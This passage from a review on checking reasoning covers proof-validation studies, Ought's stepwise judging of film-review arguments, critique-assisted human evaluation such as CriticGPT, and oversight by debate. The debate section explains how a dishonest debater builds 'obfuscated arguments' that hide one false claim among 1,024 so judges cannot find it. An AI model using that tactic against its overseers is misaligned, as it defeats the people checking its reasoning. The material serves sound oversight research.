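Theoria can also refuse to answer when no judge has found an error. In a separate diagnostic run on 100 questions, 88 attempts finished without a technical failure, but 52 of those never reached a judge because the system couldn't produce a valid rewritten argument. The share of questions answered rose from 14.5% to 30% after only the rewriting model was replaced, although other differences between the runs may have contributed. A weak rewriter can therefore make a step-by-step method look bad even if its judges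 are good.

Some of the arguments that passed may have been unsound. Stronger outside models, which weren't given the correct answers, accepted only 61–68% of the certified arguments, depending on how the researchers combined the models' verdicts. That is well below the 87.6% of answers that were right. Some of the rejections may be mistakes, since the outside models received a shortened version of each argument and no human checked their verdicts.

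### Finding the decisive error in an agent's log

When a group of AI agents fails at a task, someone may have to find the responsible step in a long log of messages and actions. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) describes three ways for a language model to do this. It can read the whole log at once and name the responsible agent and step. It can read the log one step at a time, stopping at the step it labels as the mistake. Or it can start with the whole log, pick the half it judges to contain the mistake, and keep halving the log in the same way.

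Searching for the mistake by repeatedly halving the log takes few decisions, but an early wrong decision is hard to undo. A log of 64 steps takes six decisions. If each is right 90% of the time, independently, the search ends at the right step only 53% of the time. Reading the steps in order takes up to 64 decisions, and a false alarm before the mistake ends the search at the wrong step.

Reading forward has another disadvantage here, because the task is to find the decisive error, which may not be the first. An agent might open the wrong file, correct the mistake, and later fail for a different reason. An evaluator that has read only up to the point where the agent opens the wrong file can't know that this mistake is harmless.

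## How mathematicians and students check proofs

Mathematics educators were studying how people check proofs well before anyone asked language models to do it. They use the term "proof validation" for reading an argument and deciding whether it proves its claim. Readers in these studies normally give one verdict on the whole argument, and the researchers try to find out how the readers reached it.

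### Students judging other students' arguments

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight American undergraduates who were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Each student judged four arguments that earlier students had submitted as proofs of the same theorem, that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too.

- The muddled argument treats odd and even n² separately, uses n for two different numbers in one equation, and never properly shows that n is a multiple of 3.
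- The valid proof supposes that n is not a multiple of 3, writes it as 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, and shows that neither square is a multiple of 3.
- The argument with a gap writes n × n = 3x and concludes immediately that 3 divides n.
- The converse argument supposes that n² is a multiple of 3, states "Then n = 3m", and goes on to show that n² is a multiple of 3. In effect it proves the theorem backwards.

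The students read all four arguments and then went through them again. The table shows how many verdicts were right at the start and end of each reading.

| Argument | First reading: start | First reading: end | Second reading: start | Second reading: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled, of 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Valid, of 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Gap, of 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Converse, of 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
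| All right verdicts, of 32 | 15 | 18 | 23 | 26 |
| All "unsure" answers, of 32 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Of the students' 23 definite first verdicts, 15 were right (65%). Selden and Selden describe the first verdicts as no better than chance, but they count "unsure" as wrong. Chance is also an odd baseline, because a student who rejected all four arguments would have scored 75%.

Nearly all the wrong verdicts came from students missing errors. Only one student rejected the valid proof, and that student later reversed the verdict. At the start, the students rejected 10 of the 24 flawed arguments they saw between them, and by the end they rejected 18.

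### What explains the improvement

The interviewer stopped accepting "unsure" at the end of the second reading. This change can account for at most two of the 11 extra correct verdicts, since only two "unsure" answers were left by then.

The effects of rereading and prompting are harder to separate. The interviewer, who also taught the students' course, treated the sessions partly as teaching. The interviewer never revealed which arguments were proofs, but asked questions, explained conventions and helped repair small slips. One student first called the converse argument a proof because it resembled the muddled one. The comparison surprised the interviewer, who asked about it. Several questions later, after half a minute of silence, the student changed her mind, but a student reading alone would not have had this prompting.

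The interviewer's prompts could also make a student's judgment worse. Another student rejected the muddled argument because n² = 9n² made no sense, but eventually accepted it after the interviewer suggested that its author might have meant 9m².

The study had no control group, but a later experiment can serve as a rough one. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock gave the same four arguments to 18 first-year students at Loughborough University in England. These students worked alone, took as long as they liked and had to choose "valid" or "invalid". By Selden and Selden's answer key, 41 of their 72 verdicts were right (57%). The American students did about as well by the end of their first reading (56%), but eventually reached 81%. The Loughborough students had already taken two semesters of proof-based courses, so inexperience is unlikely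 to explain why they scored below the American students' final result.

Research on learning from textbooks also suggests that prompting matters more than rereading. As Inglis and Alcock recount, Chi and colleagues (1994) had some school students explain a biology text to themselves as they read, while others read it twice. The students who explained it learned significantly more. Later researchers found similar benefits in history, programming and statistics. But those readers were trying to understand texts they could trust, not looking for errors. The interviewer's prompts are probably the main reason for the improvement, although confirming this would require an experiment with proofs.

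### Slips in a line and faults in the structure

The students mostly noticed local errors. Five of the eight commented on the muddled argument's notation, and four on how it represented odd and even numbers.

One line of that argument contains four mistakes, none of which affects the outcome. The line leads to the conclusion that n² is a multiple of 3, which the argument had already assumed. The argument fails because this part needed to show that n itself is a multiple of 3. Most students spent a long time trying to make sense of the line without noticing that it was irrelevant.

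A reader who rejects an argument over such a slip may be right by luck. The student who objected to n² = 9n² correctly rejected the argument until the interviewer helped him fix the notation. The fix removed his reason for rejecting the argument but left its serious faults in place.

Only two students explained that the converse argument proved the wrong thing, and they were also the only two who had proved the theorem themselves at the start of the interview. Selden and Selden class this as a structural error and recommend teaching students to look for such errors. But a reader who properly checked every line would have caught it without thinking about the structure, because "Then n = 3m" doesn't follow from n² being a multiple of 3.

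When asked how they read proofs, the students said they went slowly, checked every line, and made sure that everything had support. But their verdicts suggest that they often relied on a feeling that the argument made sense. One student marked the converse argument as a proof and noted that it was the easiest of the four to understand.

### How mathematicians read the same arguments

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) gave these four arguments and up to four harder ones to eight research mathematicians, who thought aloud as they read. All the arguments were in number theory, which none of the mathematicians specialized in.

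Seven of the eight mathematicians began by working out what kind of proof they were reading, mainly from what it assumed. They checked the individual lines only if the structure was acceptable. One reached "Then n = 3m" in the converse argument, said that it assumed the conclusion, and immediately rejected the argument. The eighth always started with the individual lines.

Between them, the mathematicians read 225 assertions that they could reasonably have questioned. They accepted 122 without comment, rejected 20 and couldn't decide about six. In the remaining 77 cases they were unsure at first and then found a reason to accept the assertion:

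| How they resolved the doubt | Cases |
|---|---|
| A short proof of the assertion | 15 |
| An informal argument from the properties of the numbers involved | 33 |
| Examples alone | 19 |
| Some other way | 10 |

Some mathematicians used examples to look for a counterexample, choosing the cases most likely to supply one. Others worked through one case and saw that the same reasoning would apply to all of them. Twice, a mathematician checked a single example and moved on. One of these checks was of the claim that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 whenever a is even. The mathematician worked out that 3² + 1 is 10 and accepted the claim. It is true, but many false claims would have passed the same test.

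Even experts don't verify every step in full, and how closely they check depends partly on who wrote the proof. Six of the eight mathematicians said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Four said they would be quicker to assume a dubious line was wrong if a student had written it. One, who worked in analysis, said he could trust his sense of an argument's flow in his own field but had to check every step in number theory. These are self-reports, and the dispute over skimming gives some reason to treat them with caution.

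### The unstated reason between two lines

Most lines of a proof rely on an unstated general principle, which researchers call a warrant. In the argument with a gap, the step from n × n = 3x to "3 divides n" works only because a prime number that divides a product must divide one of its factors. To check such a step, a reader has to notice that it needs a warrant, work out what the warrant is, and decide whether it is true.

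Students often fail to find the flaw in an invalid proof. As Weber recounts, Alcock and Weber (2005) asked 13 mathematics undergraduates to judge a flawed proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two had a legitimate mathematical reason. Scoring only their verdicts would give a detection rate of 46%, although only 15% found a real fault.

Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and the 18 students to look for signs of warrant-checking. The participants read Selden and Selden's four arguments, a derivation of the integral of 1/x, and a flawed proof that infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1. One line of the flawed proof is the false statement that every number leaving remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This is true of 5 but not of the next such number, 9, whose only prime factor is 3.

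| Argument | Mathematicians who accepted it, of 12 | Students who accepted it, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Muddled | 0 | 9 |
| Converse | 0 | 11 |
| Primes of the form 4k + 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Valid proof | 7 | 11 |
| Gap | 5 | 4 |
| Integral of 1/x | 6 | 11 |

The mathematicians rejected the three clearly flawed arguments in all 36 cases. The students rejected them in 26 of 54 cases and accepted the converse argument exactly as often as the valid proof.

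Students and mathematicians took about the same time overall, but students spent 55% of their viewing time on formulae, compared with 45% for mathematicians. Both groups looked at formulae for a similar time (370 seconds for students and 349 seconds for mathematicians), so the difference came from mathematicians spending longer on the words, which contain most of the logic. This fits Selden and Selden's view that students concentrate on surface features, but it doesn't show that looking at formulae causes students to miss errors.

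Mathematicians also moved between lines about 50% more often than students, 78.8 times per proof compared with 53.3. The extra movements were mostly between neighbouring lines. The groups did not differ significantly in longer jumps.

Inglis and Alcock tested whether these eye movements were searches for warrants by counting how often readers of the primes argument looked from a line to the one before it and back. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at places that needed a warrant than at places that didn't, and students did it 5.0 more times. However, these figures appear to be totals, and six places needed a warrant while only two did not. A reader who looked back equally often everywhere would therefore still show a difference, and it would be larger for a group that looked back more in general. So the mathematicians clearly compared neighbouring lines more than the students did, but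 it is less certain that they did so specifically where the logic required it.

Inglis and Alcock suggest training students to ask the three questions about warrants at each line of a proof. They cite self-explanation training in other subjects, where a short training package raised comprehension scores by 30%. Readers trained this way would check each step separately but still give one verdict on the whole proof.

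### Whether mathematicians skim first

Several of Weber's participants said they first read through a proof to get the big picture and then went back for the details. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) later interviewed other mathematicians about their reading. They distinguished "zooming in", or filling in the reasoning between successive lines, from "zooming out", or looking at how the main parts of a proof fit together.

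Inglis and Alcock found no sign of an initial skim in the eye movements they recorded. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time. The figure was also 50% for the valid proof, although its two cases and overall contradiction might seem to give readers a reason to look ahead. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually scanned a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't.

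Weber and Mejía-Ramos replied in 2013 that the averages hid differences between individual readings. In their analysis, half of the mathematicians had read through the integral argument within the first 30% of their time. They also objected that the proofs were too short to show how experts normally read.

Inglis and Alcock replied in *Skimming* (2013) that a single early glance at the last line doesn't amount to reading the proof. One mathematician looked at that line after 0.6% of the reading time, then moved steadily through the proof and didn't look at it again until 51%. From the full plots, they judged that no mathematician had finished a first read-through of the integral argument in much less than 30% of the reading time, which is slow for a skim. They agreed that longer proofs might give different results.

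Mathematicians believe that they skim proofs. Mejía-Ramos and Weber surveyed 118 of them for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014), and 92% agreed that it was "not uncommon" for them to skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line. Large majorities also said they skimmed when refereeing.

In *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) recorded ten mathematicians reading research papers from their own fields, as if preparing to review them for a database. The papers ran from 4 to 53 pages, and the readings lasted between 17 and 65 minutes. None of the mathematicians skimmed their paper, which the researchers defined as reaching the last third of it within the first third of the reading time. Five read roughly straight through, three did so and then reread certain sections, and two followed no clear pattern. The researchers also found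 no skimming within the first self-contained argument of each paper.

Inglis and Alcock calculate that this result would be almost impossible if 92% of mathematicians skimmed. But the survey asked whether skimming was "not uncommon", and mathematicians who skim only sometimes could still say yes. If 92% of mathematicians skimmed on one occasion in five, ten recordings would contain no skims about 13% of the time. The participants were also reading to understand rather than to check validity, and they had to page through their papers one screen at a time, which makes jumping ahead more awkward than on paper.

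Inglis and Alcock allow that "skimming" may mean something slower to mathematicians, perhaps even the whole hour-long reading. On the evidence so far, mathematicians seem to make a quick pass over the entire text much less often than they report. This is consistent with Weber's observation that they consider structure first, because the opening lines of a proof often show whether it proceeds by contradiction or by cases, and eye movements can't show when a reader recognises this.

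### Experts who disagree about the same proof

Selden and Selden assumed that mathematicians agree almost uniformly on whether an argument is a proof. In Inglis and Alcock's experiment, five of the 12 mathematicians rejected the argument that Selden and Selden had called "The Real Thing". Across all six arguments, two randomly chosen mathematicians would have agreed about 73% of the time, compared with roughly 90% for whole proofs in the machine-learning datasets.

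The mathematicians disagreed only about the arguments without a clear mistake. Some objections were about style, such as one mathematician's comment that the valid proof had most of the right ingredients in the wrong order. Other objections were mathematical. The derivation of the integral of 1/x uses a limit that gives the exponential function, and one mathematician pointed out that the derivation's validity depends on how the author has defined exponentials and logarithms. She suspected that it worked but could not tell what the author was assuming.

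Weber's participants had similar trouble with the argument that had a gap. All eight recognised that the theorem about primes would fill the gap, but their verdicts differed because they couldn't tell whether the student was entitled to use it. Five rejected the argument, two accepted it and one declined to decide.

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked a much larger group of 109 research mathematicians to judge one purported proof in undergraduate calculus. They again found substantial disagreement.

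Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, reached a more reassuring conclusion after 94 mathematicians judged five arguments. According to the summary by Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% a purely visual one, but agreement exceeded 98% on the other three arguments, which were two typical textbook proofs (accepted) and an argument from examples alone (rejected). The mathematicians also knew that colleagues might disagree with them about the two unusual proofs.

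These results are compatible if agreement depends on how much an argument leaves out. A textbook proof states its assumptions and gives the expected amount of detail, whereas a student's proof may do neither. An answer key can therefore be reliable for false statements and polished proofs but somewhat arbitrary for sound proofs that lack detail. This mostly affects how false alarms are measured. An evaluator that rejects the argument with a gap would be right by Selden and Selden's key and wrong according to two of Weber's eight mathematicians. A benchmark can reduce the problem by specifying what individual steps and whole proofs may assume.

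### Evidence on steps and wholes

None of these researchers compared people who marked every line with people who gave only a verdict. Alcock and Weber's finding bears most directly on that comparison, because they recorded both the verdict and the reason for it from the same readers, and most of the correct rejections had no sound reason behind them. The eye movements showed that mathematicians spent much of their effort comparing neighbouring lines even though nobody had asked them to judge individual steps, so an expert's single verdict already involves a good deal of step-checking.

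The idea that attention to small slips makes readers miss structural faults has weaker support. It rests mainly on interviews with eight students, and nobody has shown that they would have noticed the structural faults without the slips. The converse, that checking each line helps readers find faults, would be a good idea to test. Students who had to mark each line would have to decide whether "Then n = 3m" follows, and most of the students who gave only an overall verdict seem never to have considered that question.

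## People judging arguments in parts or with written critiques

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by the research organisation Ought (2020), describes an experiment in which participants judged single steps of arguments about film reviews they hadn't read. The experiment comes closer than the proof-reading studies to testing what happens when people judge an argument one part at a time.

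### One step per judge

To prepare an argument, an expert on Ought's staff read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. One claim was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". Even if the claim was false, the expert then supported it with subclaims and backed each subclaim with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined each step.

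Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated the probability that the claim was true if all the subclaims were. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated the probability that it was true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought used a percentile of their estimates as the step's score. Ought accepted the claim only if every step scored above a threshold, which is the same as rejecting a solution if any step looks wrong.

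For comparison, other judges saw only the claim, or the claim with quotations but no subclaims.

| | Claim alone | Claim with quotations | Claim with subclaims, judged in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims rejected | 26 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 24 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Ought chose the percentile and threshold separately for each column after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. This can make a result look better than it is. The first column shows 55%, even though those judges had no evidence and got 20 of 51 claims right when they had to guess.

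For the arguments judged in steps, the best-fitting rule took the 1st percentile of the estimates, which is close to the lowest one, and rejected any step that scored below 23%. Each argument received about 32 estimates, so one very sceptical judge was usually enough for the rule to reject it. This explains why the rule rejected nearly all the false claims and more than half of the true ones. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought reports accuracies between 55% and 67% for three other settings.

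The experiment had no condition in which judges saw the complete argument or the full review. The single judgement of a claim with its quotations is closest to a whole verdict. Ought could not show that judging in steps did better than this, even though the stepwise version had some advantages. The experts were told to choose claims that subclaims would support well, and some stepwise judges saw more text.

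Ought also examined the mistakes under a more lenient rule, which accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. In eight of the nine, the judges overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread abroad despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert couldn't point this out because rebuttals had to be quotations, and no short quotation shows that evidence is missing.

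The experts also lost evidence when they cut up the reviews. Another false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, based on quotations where they were called "kids" and "brats". Details elsewhere in the review, such as one character's college degree, suggested that they were older, but no short passage made this clear. Of the 12 true claims that the rule rejected, six had indirect or ambiguous evidence that was hard to fit into a small argument. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the 12, so not all of these errors are evidence against judging in steps.

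### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Ought's divided arguments averaged about four steps. In much larger arguments, even an expert who knows the conclusion is false may be unable to find the false step. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes how this happened in debates between people about physics problems.

In Barnes and Christiano's structured debates, two debaters defended different answers. Each supported an answer with smaller claims, and the debate then moved to one disputed claim. This repeated until the judge could decide a small question, so the judge never had to check the whole argument. They recruited judges online and accepted only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This gave them attentive judges who needed the debaters' help with the physics.

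The method relies on the honest debater steering the discussion towards the flaw. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal error that the honest debater can't locate.

They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of smaller primes nobody has found. A dishonest debater trying to deny that these factors exist can pick a number X and make two claims: that no prime factor is smaller than X, and that none is larger. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but not which one. Anyone who could reliably tell which claim to attack could find a factor by repeating this for different values of X.

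Barnes and Christiano also give a general construction in formal logic. To argue for a false statement F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, and exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false, and if A is false, the first claim is false.

The debater can then split each claim again. To defend A, the debater picks another uncertain statement, B, and claims both "if B, then A" and "if that conditional is true, then A". Both claims are true if A is true, but if A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. Splitting "if A, then F" in the same way gives four claims in total, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

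A judge who examines one of those claims at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. Repeatedly choosing the more suspicious half doesn't help either, because nobody knows which half contains the error. Checking every claim would work for a perfect judge. But by the arithmetic for derived verdicts, a judge with a false alarm rate of only 0.2% would accept 13% of sound arguments of this length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) adds that an argument in which people can check every step may be far too long to write out in full.

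The honest debater can't win just by saying there must be an error somewhere, because the dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. Honest arguments in the physics debates also grew long. Two of them had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. On the smallest claims they reached, the debaters' confidence differed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%). Barnes and Christiano think judges would often have to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which is probably unreasonable.

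An obfuscated argument, unlike one whose fault lies in no single step, contains a small false claim that judges fail to find, though they may be able to recognise it when shown it. An expert can therefore reach a correct and well-founded verdict on the whole argument without having a specific objection.

It is unclear how often this would happen in ordinary reasoning. Barnes and Christiano give example arguments but no accuracy figures, and hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Their debaters were also trying to hide errors, unlike most people who write a faulty proof. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, still treats obfuscation as a problem for existing debate methods of this type, partly because the dishonest strategy takes little computation.

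### What a critique changes

A written critique points to a suspected flaw and explains it. Checking that one objection should be easier for the evaluator than searching the whole solution. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bug in a program, which is easier to verify than to find.

The benefit depends on how people respond to false critiques as well as true ones. Suppose that an evaluator working alone has a detection rate D and a false alarm rate A. A critic identifies the real flaw in a flawed solution with probability g, and the evaluator accepts a correct critique with probability v. On a sound solution, the critic alleges a flaw with probability h, and the evaluator believes it with probability w. If the evaluator still reads the solution, and the critic's successes and mistakes are independent of the evaluator's,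 the new rates are

detection rate = D + (1 − D)gv

false alarm rate = A + (1 − A)hw.

For example, suppose an evaluator catches 40% of flawed solutions and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If a critic finds the flaw 70% of the time and the evaluator accepts 90% of correct critiques, the detection rate rises to 78%. If the critic also alleges a flaw in every sound solution and the evaluator believes 20% of these allegations, the false alarm rate rises to 28%. Balanced accuracy still improves, from 65% to 75%. But if the evaluator believes more than 42% of the false allegations, balanced accuracy is lower than it would be without the critic. At 60%, it falls to 57%.

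A study of critiques needs to include sound solutions as well as flawed ones, but the two best-known experiments with people mostly measured the benefit of critiques on flawed material.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to find as many faults as they could in short summaries of one aspect of a text. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques written by a language model, with its estimate of how helpful each was, and could adopt or edit any of them. The model had to write critiques even when a summary was perfect.

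People with critiques found about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone. That increase doesn't prove their verdicts improved, because some of the extra faults may not have been real. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

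A set of deliberately misleading summaries gives stronger evidence. Each summary's writer planted a hard-to-detect flaw, then checked whether others had found it and whether their other criticisms were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| People who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

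People found planted flaws substantially more often with critiques, although more than half still missed them. They also made more invalid criticisms, even though the share of valid ones barely changed. If the last two rows cover the same criticisms, the number of invalid ones per summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. A person who rejected a summary over any criticism would therefore probably raise more false alarms with critiques, but the test included no sound summaries on which to measure this.

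The task was also fairly easy. People needed at most about ten minutes per summary, so the result may not apply to a proof that takes an expert an hour.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether their models' critiques conveyed what the models seemed able to detect about an answer's quality. They compared two methods of picking the better of two answers. In one, a model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, without naming one. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and people judged the critiques for validity and severity. On artificial tasks with known answers, simple programs replaced the people.

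For summaries, the unexplained estimates led to better choices than the critiques, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. The estimates also did better on a logic task in which a critique had to name a broken condition. Critiques did better on addition, where they had to name a wrong digit, and on reading-comprehension questions. So pointing to a flaw can lead to a better or a worse choice than an overall verdict, depending on the task. The estimates for summaries may have had an unfair advantage, because a model could recognise a careless author's writing style without detecting any particular mistake.

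### Critiques of code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, also at OpenAI, studied a more practical task, reviewing Python code written by ChatGPT. They trained a critic called CriticGPT, which quotes a passage of code and explains what is wrong with it. To create difficult tests, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

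Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the code either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments. A review took about 50 minutes. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors working alone. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, but also to their unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

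CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. For naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's output, contractors using CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented or trivial problems. The contractors often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, so they mostly checked objections instead of searching for bugs. This is good evidence that people can filter out some false critiques, although they did not remove all of them.

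A critic can also be more or less strict. McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and selected one using a quality score plus an adjustable bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that left out fewer serious problems but included more false ones. Comparing a critic with a human reviewer at one setting therefore has the same weakness as any comparison of evaluators that differ in strictness.

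The researchers also ran a critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic flagged an answer, another contractor read it with the critique and, in 24% of cases, found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic seems useful for deciding what to recheck, but the comparison overstates how much it improved judgement, because the 24% covers only flagged answers and some contractors may have believed a false critique.

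The main tests used short programs with known bugs, so they don't show how often the critic would make a person reject correct code. McAleese and colleagues also didn't study bugs spread across many lines, which are harder to point to and explain.

In mathematics, judges for the Open Proof Corpus saw lists of possible issues generated by o4-mini. The lists didn't appear to bias their verdicts, which eases the concern that false critiques mislead judges, but this doesn't show how many more errors the judges caught with the lists.

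*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) extends the approach to critiques of other critiques, and considers this effective both between people and between people and models. It suggests that higher levels of critique may help because they move people's attention from specific details to more abstract principles, which is almost the opposite of checking individual steps. Each critique also gives the next evaluator an organised account to start from. A test that varied the abstraction and the organised account separately would show which one matters.

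### Rejecting a solution for the right reason

Researchers studying critiques need material in which experts have identified the real errors, so that they can tell whether a judge rejected a solution because of its flaw or for some other reason. Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* partly for this purpose. It includes the legal, surgical and Lojban arguments and the program explanations described earlier, and three sets of complete solutions or answers.

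- **University mathematics and science:** GPT-4 inserted errors into 95 expert-written solutions, and the researchers reviewed and corrected the results.
- **Graduate-level science:** GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions to 191 questions, and experts revised most of them to make the errors harder for a non-expert to notice.
- **Medicine:** Clinicians reviewed GPT-4's own answers to exam questions, most of which the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 got them wrong. The main tests use the 222 questions on which at least one clinician agreed with the official answer.

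Recchia and colleagues asked language models to give, in each response, both a verdict and an explanation of any error they found. Another model checked whether the explanation matched the experts' description of the error. Readers can use the scores to compare how well models detect a flaw with how well they identify it on the same items, which isn't possible with ProcessBench's published scores.

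| Evaluator | Science: sound accepted | Science: flawed rejected | Science: error identified | Medicine: sound accepted | Medicine: flawed rejected | Medicine: error identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 56% | 96% | 62% | 100% | 78% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 92% | 65% | 95% | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 75% | 41% | 98% | 48% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54% | 68% | 31% | 100% | 24% | 5% |
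| One clinician | | | | 92% | 44% | 34% |

The science columns cover the graduate-level questions. On these, o3-mini rejected nearly every flawed solution, but in at least a third of them it did not find the error the experts had identified. Some of these mismatches probably occurred because it is unclear which step is the first error. Even a model that was given the correct and flawed solutions, labelled as such, matched the experts only 74% of the time.

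The usefulness of o3-mini's critiques could vary greatly by subject. On the science questions, it wrongly flagged 85 of the 191 sound solutions, so a person using its critiques would have to dismiss many false objections. In medicine, it flagged none of the 62 sound answers. It also did better than the clinician in every column, so a clinician who overruled its objections might easily make the final verdict worse. These are estimates of what the critiques would be like, since Recchia and colleagues didn't test people assisted by them.

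Their programming data come closer to the task of judging a critique. Evaluators read an explanation of why a program did or didn't work and had to identify what was wrong with the explanation. Across explanations with right and wrong verdicts, human programmers and o3-mini each matched the reference description of the fault about 60% of the time. On faulty explanations that reached the right verdict, the programmers matched it 26% of the time and o3-mini 24%. Some of the mismatches may be legitimate differences, because a bad explanation can contain several faults and one annotator wrote the reference. But the drop suggests that a critique with the right verdict and the wrong reason is particularly hard to catch, even for someone who knows the subject.

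## Errors that appear only when the solution is read as a whole

If every line of a solution follows from the problem and the lines before it, then every line is true whenever the problem's assumptions are true. If the last line is also what the problem asked for, the solution is right. Guo and colleagues define correct reasoning in nearly the same way, but they leave out the condition on the last line and check final answers separately. A proof has no final answer to check, so a sound proof of the wrong theorem would meet their definition.

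A global error is a fault that no written step shows when read alone. By the argument above, it can only be in one of these places:

- a step that the solution needs but doesn't contain
- context that the evaluator didn't see
- a word or symbol that changes its meaning between lines
- a last line that answers a different question

### A proof with a missing case

Take the claim that n² + n + 1 is never divisible by 3 when n is a whole number. Here is a proof:

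1. If n = 3k, then n² + n + 1 = 3(3k² + k) + 1, which leaves remainder 1.
2. If n = 3k + 2, then n² + n + 1 = 3(3k² + 5k + 2) + 1, which also leaves remainder 1.
3. So n² + n + 1 is never divisible by 3.

Suppose a proof claims that n² + n + 1 is never divisible by 3, but checks only n = 3k and n = 3k + 2. Every calculation is right, yet the claim fails for every number of the form 3k + 1, because n² + n + 1 is then 3(3k² + 3k + 1). For example, n = 1 gives 3. The proof assumes without saying so that its two cases cover every integer, so the error isn't in any of the written steps.

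An evaluator who checks the algebra in lines 1 and 2 will find nothing wrong. Line 3 doesn't follow from them, so a careful step-by-step check should reject it, but only if the evaluator asks which numbers the first two lines leave out. An evaluator who sees only line 3 can't tell which numbers those are. If the proof stops after line 2, it has no faulty line to reject.

An evaluator who looks at the claim itself can refute it within seconds by trying n = 1, without knowing what is wrong with the proof.

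### Other faults between the lines

The unwritten step can also be a proof that something exists. An old joke proof that 1 is the largest whole number starts by letting N be the largest. If N were greater than 1, then N² would be larger still, so N must be 1. This reasoning is valid if a largest whole number exists, but the proof doesn't establish that. The proof about the circle in *AdvancedMathBench* has the same fault, since it never establishes that a shortest curve exists.

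In a circular argument, each part can be valid given the others. Suppose a solution uses Lemma 2, that n is odd, to prove Lemma 1, that n + 1 is even, and then uses Lemma 1 to prove Lemma 2. Both inferences are correct, but both lemmas are false when n = 4. An evaluator who checks each lemma assuming the other is true will accept both.

Two distant steps can contradict each other, for example if step 3 establishes that p is odd and step 40 sets p = 2. Unless the contradiction is deliberate, as in a proof by contradiction, it means that the solution contains an error or that the problem's own assumptions conflict, but it doesn't show which step is wrong. To recognize deliberate contradictions, the evaluator has to track which assumptions are in force at each step.

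A solution can also apply a result where the assumption behind it no longer holds. For example, it might correctly derive x = a from ax = a² by assuming a ≠ 0, then use x = a for every a thirty lines later. This is an error because any x satisfies the equation when a = 0.

A change in a symbol's meaning is harder to notice. The mean value theorem guarantees that somewhere between two points, a smooth function's slope equals its average slope between them. So between 0 and π there is a c where sin has its average slope, and a c where cos does. Both statements are true, but the first c is π/2, or about 1.57, and the second is about 0.69 or 2.45. Because both are called c, a solution can easily treat them as the same number.

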